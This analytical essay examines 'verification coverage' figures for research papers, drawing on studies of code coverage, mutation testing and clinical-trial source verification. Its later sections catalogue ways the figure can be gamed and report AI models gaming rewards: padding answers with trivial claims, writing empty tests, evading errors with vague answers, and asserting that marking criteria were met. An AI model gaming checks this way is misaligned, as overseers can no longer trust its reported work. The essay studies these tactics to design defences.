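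The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review had not yet begun. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. A coverage report on the ten results could therefore give 12 out of 12 for proofs checked by Lean, but the published status supports only 0 out of 12 for formal statements that an independent person has compared with the text. Of these two checks, only the comparison with the text could reveal a change like `3 < n`.

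Two such figures can be far apart, as a project by Meta shows. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 statements that Lean had accepted. For one book, it reported that 56% of the target statements had a formal version. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's statements, couldn't find one without a fatal error, and put the true share at 0%. Another user, Brian Nugent, said that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only with results that were already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. These comments come from a forum discussion, not a systematic audit, but Meta's own tests for faithfulness, done mostly with other AI systems, evidently missed many errors.

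A formalisation can also leave out a result. Suppose a paper states 20 theorems and an AI agent writes a Lean file that contains only three of them. The file compiles, although it covers just 15% of the theorems. The compiler can't detect that the other 17 are missing, because it has no list of the paper's theorems.

People sometimes compare the formal statements with the text at length. When OpenAI sent outside experts its proof that a quantum theory called pure Yang–Mills exists mathematically, they mainly checked that the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. For a proof that Lean has already accepted, that is the most useful thing for an expert to check first, though *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, makes it sound like a shortcoming ("mainly just checking").

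The post's stronger objection is to claims that no formal proof covers. The 1,147 pages that OpenAI had given the experts also included a related theory, which the company described as a unified completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them. The post points out that this theory has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. Lean can confirm that a mathematical object exists, but a physicist has to judge whether it is a unified completion of the Standard Model.

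## What coverage figures predicted in software testing and clinical trials

Research papers don't yet have coverage figures, so nobody knows whether papers with higher figures are more reliable. But programmers have long recorded how much of a program their tests run, and clinical trial monitors have long recorded how much of the data they have compared with patients' files.

### 31,000 test suites

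In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and built test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, 31,000 in total. For each suite, they measured coverage and counted how many mutants (small deliberate faults) it detected.

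Each test suite received two scores. The raw score is the share of all mutants that the suite killed, and the normalised score is the share it killed of the mutants in code it ran. Suppose suite A runs 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%), even though A tests the code it runs more thoroughly.

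The table gives the Kendall correlation between each score and statement coverage. A correlation of 0.94 means that in about 97% of pairs of suites, the suite with higher coverage also had the higher score. At 0.50 this falls to 75%, and at 0 to 50%.

| Program | Coverage and raw score | Coverage and normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
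| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These correlations partly reflect suite size, because larger suites have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, every correlation fell. Most correlations with the normalised score became low (under 0.4), and most with the raw score became moderate (0.4 to 0.7). For Joda Time, the correlation dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score stayed between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better predictors than statement coverage.

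Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may reveal an inadequate test suite, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective, so coverage makes a poor target. However, their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, where the relationship between coverage and effectiveness may be different. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Chekam and others in which failure detection rose significantly only once coverage was high.

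The normalised score corresponds to a checker's detection rate on the claims it examines. The low correlations at fixed size suggest that coverage is a poor indicator of how carefully someone checked.

### The dispute over suite size

Six years later, Holmes co-wrote a paper that rejects this way of controlling for size. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that developers write tests to try out a new feature or reproduce a bug, and that the number of tests follows from those aims. A hundred tests picked at random from a large pool are therefore a poor model of any suite that a developer would write.

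Coverage and test suite size also rise together, so fixing one removes much of the variation in the other. Checks on a research paper could be an extreme case. If each check covers exactly one new claim, every 40-claim paper with ten checks has 25% coverage. Coverage can't correlate with anything among those papers, even if it is informative in general. The dispute over size exists partly because one software test may run three lines of code and another three thousand.

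Studies of real faults have a further difficulty, because a suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. Its upper limit is

maximum correlation = φ ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a share p of the curve's area on one side. The limit is 0.80 if half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 if 10% or 90% do.

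One fault in the Closure compiler shows the effect. Of the 6,068 available tests, 23 detect the fault. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so the correlation between mutation score and detection can't exceed 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, more than half of that maximum. This limit doesn't undermine the 2014 results, because Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of mutants instead of a single fault. The objection about unrealistic suites still applies to those results.

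Chen and colleagues propose instead comparing test suites built for coverage with random suites of the same size. For each of 231 real faults, they built the coverage suites by choosing tests at random and keeping only those that ran new code. These suites detected the faults more often than the random ones. They also did at least as well as suites built to kill mutants, until the available tests could reach no more uncovered code. After that, choosing tests that killed more mutants improved detection further, so the best method overall was to select tests for coverage first and then for killing mutants.

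This is evidence that coverage is a good guide to what to test next, but weaker evidence that the final percentage is a good measure of a test suite's quality. When the researchers cut suites down to the tests needed to keep the same coverage, many lost much of their ability to detect the fault. Most suites cut down to the tests needed to kill the same mutants could still detect it.

Comparisons between whole programs disagree too. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 250 Java projects in which statement coverage strongly predicted the share of mutants killed. But *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* cites work by Kochhar and others on 100 Java projects, which found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs discovered after release, even after allowing for the length or complexity of the code. These bugs are closer to what users care about than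 killed mutants are, but they are a noisy measure, because a popular project may well attract both more tests and more bug reports.

### Mutants and real faults

Most of these studies used mutants because nobody knows how many real faults a program contains. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the substitution on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. Developers usually add or strengthen a test when they fix a fault, so that the test suite will detect it in future. The study compared suites with and without that change, in 480 pairs.

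| | Pairs | Mutation score rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage rose | 222 | 209 (94%) |
| Coverage stayed the same | 258 | 153 (59%) |
| All | 480 | 362 (75%) |

In more than half of the pairs, the suite gained the ability to detect a real fault without any change in its coverage. The mutation score was more sensitive, but where coverage stayed the same, the improved test killed an average of only two extra mutants.

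The same could easily happen with a research paper. Suppose someone checks 8 of a paper's 10 numbers by quickly searching the log files, then replaces that search with a careful trace of each number to the right run. Coverage is still 8 out of 10. The share of planted errors caught should rise, but only if some of them are errors that the quick search misses and the trace catches.

For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), the improved tests killed no extra mutants. Just and colleagues examined these faults by hand and decided that better mutation tools could have imitated 32 of them. The other 63 had no obvious equivalent among small changes to code. In 37 of those, the developers had chosen a wrong or inadequate algorithm and had to modify or rewrite it. Planted errors in papers are similarly poor substitutes for mistakes that affect a whole study, such as grouping genes by name.

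The researchers also used 35,141 automatically generated suites to test whether suites with higher mutation scores are more likely to detect real faults. They compared suites that detected a fault with suites that missed it, counting only the mutants that both had reached. The suite that detected the fault had the higher score between 66% and 81% of the time on average, depending on the program, compared with 50% by chance. The mutation score therefore helps predict fault detection beyond what coverage predicts, but someone using it to choose between two suites would still often choose the wrong one.

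Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) reached a more negative conclusion in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. For each fault, they sampled 10,000 test suites at each of 20 sizes. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When size was fixed, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. The limit on yes-or-no correlations applies here and probably explains part of the drop.

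In their other test, which doesn't depend on correlations, they compared the tenth of suites with the highest mutation scores at each size with all the suites of that size. The top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. But they did not do significantly better for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults.

Papadakis and colleagues found that, for half of the faults, the tests detected at least one mutant in almost the same pattern as the fault itself. Such mutants made up less than 1% of the total, and the rest mostly added noise, which can make the average score uninformative. The 24 background facts in the 40-claim paper have a similar effect on its coverage.

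### Tests written by AI

Recent studies repeat these comparisons with tests written by language models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods, each of which had once contained a real bug. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. The models saw the corrected method in one condition and the buggy version in the other.

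| Comparison | Correlation between branch coverage and real bugs detected |
| --- | --- |
| Between models that saw correct code | 0.86 |
| Between suites by one model that saw correct code | Usually below 0.2 |
| Either comparison, with models that saw buggy code | Weak (below 0.4) |

With correct code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to detect more bugs. The correlation was still 0.86 when every suite was limited to five or ten tests, so the number of tests doesn't explain it. It was statistically significant, though based on only 13 data points. The raw mutation score also had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection. Among suites by the same model, neither measure predicted bug detection well.

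The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to research. One method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version returned "not equal" when Java stored them in different ways. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" and "abc" are not equal. The test ran the faulty line, passed, and added to coverage. If a developer later corrected the method, the test would fail.

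Someone who checks a research paper is nearly always in this position, because no corrected version exists. Suppose an AI checker reads a paper's evaluation script, assumes the script is right, and confirms that it produces the reported score. Coverage goes up by one claim, but if the script calculates the wrong quantity, the checker has repeated the authors' mistake. The correlation of 0.86 is therefore no reason to expect a similar result for research papers. A checker can reduce the problem by working out from the paper's text what the script should do before reading the script.

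Zhao and colleagues don't report mutation scores for buggy code, because mutation testing starts with a test suite that passes. A test that exposes the existing bug fails before the code is mutated, so the procedure would exclude the tests that matter most.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100% across the AI-written suites that ran, but widely varying mutation scores. The correlation between mutation score and coverage was 0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches. Longer suites tended to have lower mutation scores, with correlations of −0.31 for the number of test functions and −0.39 for lines of test code. If AI checkers made full coverage easy to reach for research papers, the coverage figure could lose its value in the same way, because a journal where every paper reported 100% couldn't use it to tell which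 papers to trust.

### What a low figure shows

Defenders of coverage can accept nearly all of this. They argue that a low figure limits how many faults the tests can detect, which doesn't depend on any correlation. A test can't find a fault in code that it never runs. If the faults are spread evenly and the tests run 20% of a program, they can detect at most 20% of the faults. At 90% coverage, the limit rises to 90%, but the tests could still detect none.

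The argument is even stronger for a list of gaps than for a percentage. An 80% coverage figure for the 40-claim paper helps an editor very little. An editor who learns that nobody has checked any of its four claims about method knows what to ask for next, even if the 32 existing checks were careless.

Ivanković (2014), writing on Google's testing blog, described three camps on code coverage. Some people wanted to enforce a minimum percentage on all code, some used coverage to find neglected code but didn't trust that covered code was well tested, and others thought measuring it was harmful because it gave a false sense of security. By 2019 Google was computing coverage for a billion lines of code a day in seven programming languages, according to *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019). The paper recommends applying the results to each change when another programmer reviews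 it.

Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) advise reviewers to look at the particular lines that no test runs and decide whether that risk is acceptable. They consider this more valuable than fixating on an arbitrary target. For example, a line that only writes to a debugging log may not need a test. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) note that standard coverage treats every line as equally important, although developers do not, and they designed a version that directs developers to important untested code. The weights described earlier could rank a paper's unchecked claims in the same way.

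Mutants need to be selected in a similar way. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* notes that many are redundant, equivalent or uninteresting, so dealing with all of them would waste a lot of a developer's time. Google's practice of using coverage first and mutants afterwards resembles the order that did best in Chen and colleagues' experiment, though Google chose it for practical reasons. The company's advice about interpreting coverage gaps comes from engineers who built the tools and watched people use them. It is credible as practical experience, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the practice prevented.

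The defenders' argument is slightly weaker for research than for code. A coverage tool automatically records every line that runs, but a research record depends on people reporting their checks, and a colleague may have checked a derivation carefully without telling anybody. A low figure for a paper therefore means that much of it has no recorded check.

Checks can also expose errors in claims they weren't aimed at. A failed replication of a conclusion may lead someone to a mistake in the method, even though nobody had checked the method's description directly. The 20% limit in the example above is exact for a program whose faults are spread evenly, but only approximate for a paper.

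### Checking every entry in a clinical trial

Medicine's nearest equivalent to line-by-line coverage is source data verification. Hospital staff copy patients' results from the medical files into the trial's records. Monitors working for the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, then compare those entries with the files. Sponsors often had them check every entry, or 100% coverage.

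Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 142 in their file but 124 in the trial's records. A monitor who compares the two will find the error. But if a nurse used a cuff of the wrong size, both will contain the same wrong number, and the monitor will find no discrepancy. The comparison tests only whether someone copied the number correctly, and the same is true of tracing a number in a paper to its log.

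Checking trial entries against patient files may find errors that matter less than those it misses. Copying errors that fall at random on treated and untreated patients mostly make the difference between the two groups harder to detect. A mistake that affects one group more than the other, such as measuring the treated patients later in the day, can make a treatment appear to have a benefit it doesn't have, even if every entry matches the files.

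Checking everything also takes time that monitors could spend on such problems. If a trial has 200 entries per patient, and ten of them record the main outcome and any serious side effects, a monitor could check those ten for every patient with 5% coverage. The monitor could then use some of the remaining time to ask how each hospital takes its measurements. Statisticians can also compare hospitals, and may notice that one hospital's results vary suspiciously little even though every entry matches its file.

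Regulators have moved away from checking everything. The International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common guidelines for medicines regulators and drug companies, revised its guideline on good clinical practice in 2025. The revision favours monitoring in proportion to risk, with most attention on what matters most to patients' safety and the reliability of the results. The change reflects a judgement about where monitors' time is most useful, but it doesn't show how well full verification had predicted sound results.

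The distinction between copying a result correctly and measuring the right thing also applies to research papers, but some of this reasoning does not. A trial's plan names its main outcome before the first patient joins, so the sponsor knows in advance which entries deserve the most attention. Most papers have no such plan, and people can reasonably disagree about which claims matter. Hospital files are also kept for patient care, whereas an AI research system may write both the paper and the log that a checker compares it with.

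### What readers infer from a check

A coverage figure can also affect readers in unintended ways. The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued that audits can produce comfort instead of knowledge. Organisations learn to keep records that auditors can inspect, and outsiders feel reassured that an audit took place without finding out what it examined or how bad things would have had to be for the organisation to fail it.

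*Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a program is ready for release, which reported a pass based on checks it had never run. This is one of nine cases in the paper where people or tools treated weak evidence as if it supported a stronger claim. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the problem. The cases weren't a random sample, so they don't show how common such failures are.

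Power's criticism doesn't apply equally to every audit. Six researchers reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had flagged and confirmed nearly all of them, so readers learned something specific about those papers. An audit report that lists its failures and describes what was examined gives readers more than comfort, while a badge reading "80% verified" probably doesn't.

Labels on individual claims can mislead readers too. Suppose a set of papers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Checkers examine 800 claims at random and recognise every false one among them, so they find about 80. If they mark only the failures, 920 claims have no mark, and 20 of those are false. A reader who treats all unmarked claims alike will put the risk that any one of them is false at 2.2%. But all 20 are among the 200 unexamined claims, where the risk is still 10%.

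Marking the successes as well solves that problem, but in the 40-claim paper, 32 ticks might make the other eight claims look safer. That inference is justified only if errors tend to occur together, and here most of the unchecked claims are of a different kind from the checked ones. Labeling each of the eight "unchecked" would at least stop readers from mistaking a missing tick for an oversight.

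## How a coverage figure can be raised without better checking

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to stop holding once a central bank relied on them for control.

At present authors gain little from high verification coverage, so those who reported 80% would probably have done the checking. That could change if a journal required 90%, a funder based payments on the figure, or a company used it as a training reward for an AI system. Authors would then look for the easiest way to raise it, which is rarely to check a claim about method. An AI system could learn to do the same without intending to, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

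The table shows how eight tactics would change the coverage figures for the 40-claim paper, which starts with coverage of 80% and weighted coverage of 40%. No journal or funder uses coverage figures yet, so the last column shows whether anyone has raised a similar score in the same way.

| Manoeuvre | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Demonstrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 40 trivial background facts and check them | 72 ÷ 80, or 90% | 55% | Yes |
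| Declare the four method claims and two conclusions uncheckable | 32 ÷ 34, or 94% | 89% | Yes |
| Make both conclusions too vague to fail, then mark them as checked | 34 ÷ 40, or 85% | 65% | Yes |
| Record an empty check for each of the eight unchecked claims | 40 ÷ 40, or 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Find a lenient checker that accepts the two unchecked numbers | 34 ÷ 40, or 85% | 45% | Partly |
| Split each checked number into three claims, and merge the unchecked claims of each kind into one | 48 ÷ 51, or 94% | 78% | Partly |
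| Relabel the four method claims as background facts | 32 ÷ 40, or 80% | 55% | No |
| Train the checker on the planted errors that will test it | 32 ÷ 40, or 80% | 40% | No |

The weights are still 1, 3, 9 and 15, and every listed claim gets the full weight for its kind. The last tactic inflates the detection rate without changing either figure.

### Padding

Padding works because the paper still has eight unchecked claims while the total grows. Another 80 trivial facts would bring coverage to 95%.

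Easy claims raise a paper's coverage figure. They also raise scores on FActScore, an accuracy measure that splits an AI-written biography into small claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary biographies by the language model Mistral scored 54%. After the researchers trained it to write obvious facts, it scored 83%, and after they trained it to repeat itself in different words, it scored 78%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82% with obvious facts. The researchers also made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

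Jiang and colleagues designed a filter that keeps only informative, distinct claims. It starts from statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this is a person". A model estimates the probability p that each claim is true, given those statements, and the claim's informativeness is −log p. A claim with a 90% chance of being true has an informativeness of 0.11, and one with a 1% chance has 4.6. The filter selects the set of claims with the highest total informativeness in which no claim implies another. With the filter, the score for obvious facts fell from 83% to 36% and the score for repetition from 78% to 22%, while ordinary biographies lost only about four points. Ordinary medical answers lost 12 points, so the filter can also penalise honest text.

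Claims can also be informative but irrelevant. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they used a claim-checking score as a training reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
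| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

An AI judge made the comparisons in the last column. The model with the highest accuracy gave the least helpful answers, because it added true statements with little bearing on the question. Rewarding overall quality as well as accuracy solved most of the problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Increasing the reward for detail brought the problem back.

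Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one. They trained for a tenth as long, and accuracy rose by one to three points. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies, and the reward increased with the number of such claims. But other methods that produced long answers had rates at least as high, so the reward allowed padding but did not clearly cause it in this shorter run.

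An AI filter for irrelevant claims can also remove relevant ones. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Judged against the labels they agreed on, the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a small fixed penalty from the training reward for every claim. A journal that penalised every claim would also discourage useful background. A simpler remedy is to publish the number of unchecked claims next to the percentage, since padding doesn't change that number.

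### Exclusion and omission

Coverage also rises if authors remove unchecked claims from the denominator. Amatya and colleagues found the same effect in a test of 1,000 short factual questions that scored only the questions a model attempted. The untrained model attempted 188 and got 34 right, or 18%. After one type of training, it attempted 149 and got 32 right, so its score rose to 21% even though it gave fewer correct answers.

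The choice of denominator can affect a score more than anything else. Another of the trained models often gave answers that contained no claims. Its accuracy was 10% with these answers counted as zero and 78% with them left out.

The remedy is to keep every claim in the denominator and report separately how many claims are checkable. If six claims in the 40-claim paper were declared uncheckable, the checkable share would fall from 100% to 85%, and multiplying this by the 94% in the table would give the original 80%. The drawback is that papers that withhold something for a good reason, such as patient confidentiality, would score lower than similar papers with public data.

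Authors can also raise coverage by deleting claims from the paper. Without its four method claims, the 40-claim paper would have coverage of 32 ÷ 36, or 89%, but it would be harder to replicate. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model similarly learned to avoid errors during training by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training increased the number of claims, while asking an AI judge to reward more informative answers had no noticeable effect on that number.

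That remedy conflicts with the penalty on padding, because authors add filler if they are rewarded for more claims and leave things out if they are penalised for each one. A journal could avoid both problems by listing what every paper must state, such as the data, the settings and the number of runs, and counting each missing item as an unchecked claim. Someone would have to write and maintain a list for each field.

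### Vague wording

The claim that a spam filter "performs well on realistic email" is much harder to refute than the claim that it caught 94.2% of the spam in a particular test set. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) demonstrates the effect of vaguer wording on claims from AI-written biographies. Several models rewrote the claims in less specific terms, and every model raised the FActScore, including an ordinary language model given only the instruction to make each claim less specific until it was true.

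This can be an honest improvement, because a rough statement is better than false precision when the evidence is weak.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) recommends making a claim less specific when the evidence doesn't support a more precise one. But it warns that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy, and advises reporting how specific the claims are alongside the share that the evidence supports.

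Before checking of a research paper starts, somebody could write down, for each conclusion, a result that would contradict it. A conclusion that no result could contradict would count as unchecked, as the definition of a check already implies. Writing down these results takes time from a person who knows the field, and authors might respond with conclusions that are specific but too narrow to interest anyone.

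### Checks that could not fail

Software testing provides the most evidence of empty checks. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports test suites with 100% code coverage but a mutation score of only 4%.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes that five AI coding agents had made to test files in public projects. Of these, 80.2% had no assertions or only weak ones, such as an assertion that a result exists. Their program read only the added lines, so it could label a change weak even if the file already had strong assertions. Among new files, which avoid this problem, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

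In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classed 85.4% of the assertions in AI-written Python tests as strong, compared with 88.1% in tests written by people. This seems to contradict the result from Banik and colleagues, but both can be right because Banik and colleagues counted files rather than assertions. They counted a file without assertions as a failure, whereas such a file doesn't affect the percentages in *Beyond Test Presence*.

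Neither study shows that agents write weak tests in order to raise coverage. The evidence about incentives comes from training. *CVeDRL* (2026) reports that a reward based on code coverage led a model to test ordinary inputs and overlook boundary cases. Its designers switched to a reward that rises more steeply as coverage c approaches 100%:

reward = (e^(αc) − 1) ÷ (e^α − 1)

If α is 3, coverage of 80% earns a reward of 0.53, so the last 20 points of coverage are worth almost as much as the first 80. This reward encouraged the model to test code that is hard to reach. For a research paper, the same curve would also increase the incentive to mark the last few claims as checked without checking them.

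*Ockhamareto* (2026) gives coverage no weight in its reward, on the expectation that a model would exploit it by writing assertions that check only that a function returns something, not that the result is correct. The reward is 80% mutation score and 20% the share of tests that pass on a correct program.

An AI judge may even accept a statement that the work meets the requirements. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, during training, a model's answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the marking criteria, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. The judge could still give these answers high scores, but the scores fell when the researchers told it not to reward such statements by themselves.

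The replacement test described earlier counters this by excluding any check that still passes after somebody changes the claim. Running the test at least doubles the work, and it's awkward when people do the checking, because they may remember the original claim.

### Lenient checkers

In *Beyond fabrication*, a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first, so authors free to choose between them would have a clear reason to prefer the second. There is no evidence yet that authors choose checkers this way, which is why the table entry is "partly".

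Leniency can be hard to recognise from a checker's accuracy. In *Beyond fabrication*, the AI model and the strict checker described earlier were equally accurate on 129 numbers, in that about 89% of the numbers each accepted were traceable. But the AI model accepted almost twice as many numbers, and 11 of them were untraceable, compared with 6 for the strict checker. Authors who used the AI model would report much higher coverage, partly because it correctly accepted more of the traceable numbers.

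Results also depend on the evidence a checker consults. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, accuracy fell by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers, and their ranking changed.

Authors may also benefit from knowing which claims a checker will examine. The official judge in *Beyond fabrication* used only about 2.4 criteria per paper to check whether numbers could be traced, mostly for the main results. Papers by the agent opus-5.5 failed 14% of these criteria, close to the 8% for another agent, sol-5.6. But the strict checker, which examines numbers throughout a paper, certified 63% of sol-5.6's numbers and only 14% of opus-5.5's. The researchers hypothesize that opus-5.5 reports its main numbers correctly but is less careful with the rest.

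A journal could make coverage figures comparable by assigning the same checker to every paper, but any type of error that checker misses would then go undetected in all of them.

### Three predicted manoeuvres

Authors could raise coverage by splitting checked claims and merging unchecked ones, because the total number of claims depends on the extraction method. *MedScore* (2025) notes that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower an accuracy score. Amatya and colleagues ran the same extraction and scoring process twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Authors could therefore run an extractor ten times and submit the list with the highest coverage without editing it by hand, just as an agent can report the best of 20 training runs. Dividing a split claim's weight among its parts, as described earlier, protects weighted coverage against splitting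 but doesn't protect plain coverage.

Authors can raise weighted coverage without controlling the weights, by rewording a claim so that it falls into a lower-weighted kind. Suppose a claim about method weighs 9 and a background fact weighs 1. "We chose the settings on separate messages" is a claim about method, but it looks more like background when reworded as "Choosing settings on separate messages is standard practice, which we follow." Rewording all four method claims this way raises weighted coverage from 40% to 55%. Publishing the number of claims of each kind would help, since a paper with no claims about method would look odd. Someone other than the authors could also assign the kinds, although borderline cases would cause disputes.

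Training a checker on the planted errors used to test it would inflate its measured detection rate. With a detection rate of 50%, the checks on the 40-claim paper would catch about 20% of the error by weight. If the developer trained the checker until it found 90% of the planted errors, the estimated share would rise to 36%. But if the checker had learned to find only those errors, the true share would still be about 20%.

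Coding agents offer a partial comparison. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's results on tests it can see and on hidden ones. Making the visible tests more thorough helped when the agent was capable of the work but had lacked guidance, and could backfire when the work was difficult. Publishing a larger set of planted errors might therefore fail to produce a better checker.

### Combining the defences

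Four defences each work against several manoeuvres. An outside party can extract the claims, an auditor can choose claims at random after submission and repeat the checks on them, a journal can test checkers with undisclosed planted errors, and authors can publish several figures instead of one. In the table, "yes" means that the defence prevents the manoeuvre or makes it obvious to a careful reader. The entries are inferred from how each manoeuvre works, since nobody seems to have tested the four defences together on research papers.

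| Manoeuvre | Outside extraction | Random checks | Undisclosed errors | Several figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Exclusion | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Omission | No | No | No | No |
| Vague wording | No | No | No | Partly |
| Empty checks | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Lenient checker | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Splitting and merging | Yes | No | No | No |
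| Shifting weight | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Training on known errors | No | No | Yes | No |

Repeating even a few checks at random is an effective way to find empty ones. Suppose all eight unchecked claims in the 40-claim paper were given empty checks. An auditor who repeated five checks at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of them. Padding the paper to 80 claims would lower this to 42%, the same dilution that Bańka and Chudziak describe for false claims. Choosing the five from the 16 claims that are not background facts would raise the chance to 99%, and adding background facts would no longer lower it. The main drawback is the auditor's time, which could be considerable if one of the five checks is a replication.

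Errors planted to test a checker are hard to keep secret. If the paper is already public, a checker with internet access can compare the altered copy with the original. Each error also stops being useful once developers learn about it, so a journal would need a steady supply of new ones.

Some evidence from training suggests that a second figure helps. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes how models learned to exploit a reward for including required content. The researchers reduced the problem by also requiring each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. For a paper, the extra figures might be the number of unchecked claims, the share of claims that can be checked, coverage for each kind of claim and type of check, and the checker's detection rate. Readers may still look only at the highest figure, and a journal would have to set a minimum for each.

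None of the four defences works against omission, and they mostly fail against vague wording, because both happen before anyone extracts the claims. Human authors have some reason to avoid both, since a paper with vague conclusions and no description of its method is unlikely to impress reviewers or attract citations. An AI system whose reward depended only on the coverage figures would have no such reason.
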